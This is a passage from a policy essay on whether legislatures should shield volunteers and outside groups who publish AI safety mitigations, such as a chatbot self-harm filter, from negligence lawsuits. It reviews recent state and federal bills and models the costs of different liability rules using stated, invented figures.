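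Fathom has promoted certification in other states. An Ohio draft includes the rebuttable presumption that California dropped, according to Citizen Portal. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot program, and Virginia ordered a study of whether such a program would work.

Other proposals would protect developers that publish information about their models. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield developers from liability for their systems' errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors or engineers, use those systems (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). The developer would have to publish details of its training data, known failures and safeguards, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or fraudulently. The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

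The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* would protect a developer from liability if it had published a safety protocol and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill covers only disasters, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was weak and unlikely to pass. In May 2026 the Illinois Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills.

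At a meeting on November 12, 2026, the White House's AI task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious cyber incidents. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) attributes this account to an unnamed official. A month earlier, the task force had threatened companies with unspecified consequences. Its advice applies to regulators, so an injured person could still sue.

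### The congressional drafts of 2026

Most of the federal drafts from 2026 would add liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another duty of care for developers but had not published a text as of September (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

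A few provisions do offer protection. For example, the draft Great American AI Act, which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June, includes liability protection for sharing cybersecurity information (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). This might help someone who reported a way to steal data from a chatbot, but probably not someone who published a self-harm filter.

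The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would license outside organizations to assess the largest developers. An organization could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, but could keep it by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This is a sensible way to treat an honest evaluator, but it does not decide whether an injured person can sue.

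Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January and are preparing bills on AI testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

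### Whether an outsider's fix qualifies

None of the developer shields clearly protects an outsider who publishes a fix in good faith. The Illinois bill defines a developer as someone who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or $100 million in computing. The RISE Act covers only professional use of a developer's system, so it would not protect the makers of a filter for lonely teenagers.

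California's original bill might have protected the volunteer group by accident. Its defense was open to any defendant as long as the model had a certificate, so the group could have relied on one that the chatbot's operator had obtained. The later presumption applied only to suits against developers. The law that California finally passed applies to "development, modification, or use" of an AI system, so someone who retrains a model could offer an audit as evidence. But the law defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls needed to comply with state law, and a handful of volunteers may have no such controls.

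The AI LEAD Act's exception for changes that solely reduce risk comes closest in purpose to a safe harbor for mitigations. However, it only stops a deployer from becoming liable as a developer, and would not defeat an ordinary negligence claim over a fix that went wrong. The safe harbors that companies offer to researchers have a similar gap, because they protect testing rather than fixes and cannot stop an injured third party from suing.

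### Who and what a new law should cover

A legislature would first have to decide who counts as a helper. The mining law is a good starting point because it excludes anyone who owned the mine or helped create the waste. An AI version could exclude the model's developer, its affiliates and anyone building the mitigation under the developer's control. California's new criteria for independent auditors could help define control. They include whether the auditor depends on the company's management, and they prohibit payments that vary with the audit's result.

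Immunity is harder to justify for deployers. A bank that deploys an AI system, for example, already owes its customers reasonable care, so immunity for its safeguards would take away a right that customers have now. It would make more sense to leave the bank's duties unchanged and protect the outside developer whose safeguards it installs. The law should also cover both organizations and individuals, unlike the Volunteer Protection Act, which protects volunteers but not the organizations they work for.

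Lawmakers would also have to decide which acts qualify. A list of filters, warnings, tests and retraining would be easy to apply but could soon become outdated. A general definition, such as any change "reasonably expected to reduce serious harm overall", would cover new methods, and it would still cover the filter that causes 5 injuries while preventing 60. Retraining needs an extra limit because it can affect answers on unrelated subjects. If the group retrains the companion model to handle crises better and the model then starts giving dangerous advice about drugs, the law could still allow claims over that advice.

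Legislators could also limit which claims they block. The narrowest useful safe harbor would bar suits over harms that the mitigation merely failed to prevent, except where someone had relied on the helper and given up another precaution. Most of the 40 possible claims of this kind ought to fail anyway, so few people would lose a good case. If judges dismissed all 40 early, the group's worst-case expected cost would fall from $13.5 million a year to $2.3 million. The 5 people injured by the filter could still sue.

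### Good faith, testing and payment

As with research safe harbors, a good-faith test based on conduct would be easier to apply than one based on motives. The group could qualify for protection by stating the filter's purpose, naming its funders, publishing all its test results and warning adopters promptly about serious defects.

Legislators would then have to choose between requiring helpers to disclose their testing and requiring them to reach a particular result. Requiring a particular score is risky because experts have not agreed on how to measure a filter's safety. Haykel also warns that an audit can become obsolete within weeks as AI advances. But if disclosure alone were enough, a group could gain immunity from liability by testing its filter on ten conversations and honestly reporting that.

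A minimum amount of testing would help, although the number needs some thought. Suppose the filter wrongly reassures 1 in 200 people who need help. The chance of seeing at least one such error in *n* independent test conversations is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

The chance is only 39% with 100 conversations, but 95% with 600. A law that required 100 conversations would give immunity to many groups that didn't know their filter did this. Volunteers might be able to manage 600 if a university or public body supplied the test set.

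The law should also protect the published results. Otherwise a group that tested carefully but missed a filing deadline would have given plaintiffs a list of its filter's flaws. The law could let such a group correct minor paperwork errors without losing immunity.

The Volunteer Protection Act's $500 limit on payment would exclude many useful helpers from a safe harbor. A better test might be whether the helper sells the mitigation, since only a seller can pass the cost of lawsuits on to customers. But large companies also give software away, and they can afford to compensate people their software harms. A legislature might therefore require helpers with more than, say, $10 million in assets to carry insurance.

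### Gross negligence, proof and expiry

Most existing immunities exclude gross negligence, and there are good reasons to do the same here. Nobody should be immune after hiding test results that show a filter encourages suicide. But a plaintiff can allege gross negligence in almost any case, so a vague exception could bring back the legal bills the safe harbor was meant to remove. Legislators could give examples of gross negligence, such as releasing a filter with no testing at all, and require plaintiffs to state specific facts at the start of a lawsuit.

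The burden of proof matters for the same reason. If the group must prove that it met every condition, the case may last until trial, but a plaintiff who must prove that it didn't may need records that only the group has. A reasonable compromise would be for the group to file its published test report at the start. The plaintiff would then have to show that the report was false, that the group had broken a condition, or that it had been grossly negligent.

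Haykel suggests shifting the burden the other way for developers of AI agents. If a plaintiff showed that she was injured because an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice, a court would presume that the developer was liable unless the developer proved otherwise. Legislators could adopt both rules without contradiction, because developers usually know much more about their systems, and have more money to investigate, than the people who sue them.

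Finally, the protection needs an end date or a condition that ends it. The group could lose immunity for later injuries if it learned of a serious defect and did not warn adopters within 30 days. It should not lose immunity just because it stopped maintaining the filter, since volunteers could then never quit without risking liability. The law could instead require the group to give adopters enough notice before it stops. The scheme could expire after a few years, as the mining trial will, unless legislators find that it works.

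### The filter under four rules

The earlier estimate of $1.5 million a year assumed that the group had already taken reasonable care. To see how each rule affects testing, suppose the group has yet to decide whether to buy the $300,000 round of tests that would cut the new harms from 5 to 2. Everyone the filter injures sues for $1 million, and nobody sues over harms it missed. The other assumptions, all invented, are these:

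- Under ordinary negligence, plaintiffs win 60% of suits if the group skipped the tests and 10% if it ran them. Each defense costs $200,000.
- If the group is liable only for gross negligence, plaintiffs win 10% and 2% of suits. Each defense costs $100,000 on average, because judges dismiss some suits early.
- If the group is clearly immune, judges dismiss every suit at a cost of $20,000.

| Rule | Group's annual cost if it skips the tests | Group's annual cost if it runs them | What the 5 injured people recover if it skips them | What the 2 injured people recover if it runs them |
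|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $4.0 million | $0.9 million | $3.0 million | $0.2 million |
| Gross negligence only | $1.0 million | $0.54 million | $0.5 million | $0.04 million |
| Immunity if the group publishes its tests | $4.0 million | $0.34 million | $3.0 million | $0 |
| Full immunity | $0.1 million | $0.34 million | $0 | $0 |

The costs include the tests, and the recoveries are what injured people would get if the group could pay. If it has only $3,000, they recover almost nothing from it under any rule.

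Under ordinary negligence, the group has a strong reason to test, since testing saves it $3.1 million. But it can save a further $0.9 million by not publishing the filter. Under full immunity, testing costs the group an extra $240,000 and saves it nothing in damages, so its only reason to test would be concern for its users. If the group is liable only for gross negligence, testing saves it $460,000.

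Conditional immunity looks best in the table because it makes testing much cheaper than skipping it and leaves the group with a small bill. This works only if judges can check the conditions quickly. If plaintiffs could take disputes over the quality of the tests to trial, two defenses at $200,000 each would raise the group's cost from $340,000 to at least $700,000. The rule also does little for volunteers who don't have $300,000 for testing. As under ordinary negligence, they would have to either publish an untested filter at great risk or withdraw it. A conditional safe harbor for volunteers may therefore need public money for testing.

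If a group had done all the worthwhile tests and still injured 5 people, its expected cost would be $1.5 million under ordinary negligence, $0.6 million if it were liable only for gross negligence, and $0.1 million under conditional or full immunity. Under ordinary negligence, the 5 people would recover a total of $500,000, all of it from mistaken verdicts.

The choice between ordinary negligence and full immunity depends on how many groups would withdraw. A tested filter leaves 42 serious harms a year, an untested one leaves 45, and no filter leaves 100. Suppose groups always test under ordinary negligence, unless they withdraw, and never test under full immunity. If a fraction *q* of groups would withdraw under ordinary negligence, the average number of harms is

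42 + 58*q*

This exceeds 45 if *q* is more than about 5%. Full immunity would then prevent more harm, even though it would remove the financial reason to test. Nobody has measured how many AI helpers withdraw for fear of lawsuits, so we don't know whether the figure is above or below 5%. A filter with worse hidden flaws would raise the threshold.

### Objections to protecting helpers

The California Senate Judiciary Committee objects that immunity makes injured people bear losses they are not responsible for. Supporters of a safe harbor can answer that, without a filter, the people it would have saved bear their losses too, and that there are many more of them. This is a good argument for having the filter, but not for leaving the 5 people it injures uncompensated. The objection is therefore strongest against immunities that leave injured people with nobody else to sue.

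The committee also argues that people who cannot be sued take less care. The table supports this for a group that considers only money. Volunteers have other reasons to be careful, and they gain little by rushing. Evidence from other fields doesn't settle how much these reasons matter, so relying on them alone seems unwise. Publishing test results would add some pressure, because adopters could compare filters and reject bad ones. Certification is less reliable if the certifier depends on fees, since Haykel expects certifiers to compete for clients by being lenient.

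A safe harbor could also attract companies it was not meant for. A developer might call a new version of its companion chatbot an "emotional safety update" when the main change was to keep users talking longer. Excluding developers would prevent the simplest version of this, but a developer could still pay a friendly nonprofit to publish the same change. Protection should therefore depend on who controlled the work. It could also be limited to mitigations that adopters can inspect and remove. A rule this strict would exclude some honest helpers funded by developers, but they could ask those developers to cover their legal costs.

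Ordinary negligence law already protects people who take reasonable care, but they may still have legal bills to pay even if the court reaches the correct verdict. Freedman's point about juries looking back over a decade also applies to people who help make AI systems safer, since they may not know what standard a court will later expect.

If legal bills are the main problem, immunity may go further than necessary. A legislature could require plaintiffs to file an expert's opinion before the expensive stages of a case, as many states do for suits against doctors. It could also make plaintiffs who lose pay the defendant's legal fees. These changes would preserve good claims, although someone with little money might be afraid to bring one.

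### Protecting helpers while still paying victims

A developer could promise to pay the group's legal costs and any judgment against it. Suppose the company running the chatbot expects to compensate 20% of the people who suffer serious harm. The filter cuts the company's expected damages from $20 million to $9 million, so the company could cover the group's $1.5 million and still save $9.5 million. The injured people would keep their claims and have a better chance of collecting. But no company has much reason to make this promise if hundreds of others use the same filter and expect somebody else to pay. A developer is also unlikely to protect a helper whose work embarrasses it.

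Insurance works without the developer's cooperation. The filter alone might cost $1.95 million a year to insure, but a foundation could buy one policy for 200 free safety tools. If only one of them were as risky as the filter, the average premium would be $9,750 a year per tool. The insurer could also require testing before covering a tool. But people who publish a harmless crisis-line banner would not want to pay as much as people who publish a filter, and if they left, premiums would rise for everyone else.

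A public fund, which Haykel calls a "net", could compensate injured people regardless of who was at fault. The United States has one for vaccines, which also help many people and injure a few. A tax on vaccines has financed it since the late 1980s, and the rate is now 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. If 10 million people used chatbots with the filter, charging each of them 50 cents a year would raise $5 million a year, enough to pay $1 million to each of the 5 people the filter injured.

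However, the fund would still have to identify those 5, and statistics alone can't do that because the filter is responsible for only one in nine of the serious harms that remain. Paying all 45 people would avoid this problem, but it would raise the charge to $4.50 and the fund would be insuring users against harm from chatbots in general. It would also give the group no financial reason to test, unless the fund could recover money from helpers who had been grossly negligent.

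The last option is to protect the volunteers and hold the company that runs the chatbot liable for the filter as if the company had written it. Haykel cites the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent harm most cheaply, and argues that this is often the developer. In this case, the company chooses whether to install the filter, can see when it fails and can buy insurance.

The main risk is that the company will refuse to install the filter. Let *s* be the share of the chatbot's own serious harms for which the company expects to pay. Without the filter, it pays 100*s* in millions of dollars. With the filter, it pays 40*s* for the harms that remain, plus at most 5 for the new ones. It is better off with the filter if

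100*s* > 40*s* + 5

which means that *s* must be more than about 8%. A company that expects to pay for at least one in twelve of its chatbot's harms would therefore want the filter, even if it had to pay for every injury the filter caused.

Protecting helpers would thus work better if developers also faced stronger liability. The Illinois bill SB 3261, which Anthropic supports, would make developers liable when their models cause a child serious harm, including self-harm, according to Fortune. That would raise *s*. A law that shielded developers would lower it, and if the same state also shielded helpers, injured people might have nobody to sue. Even with strong liability for developers, people injured through a hobbyist's copy of the open-weight chatbot might recover nothing, because the hobbyist may have no more money than the volunteers.
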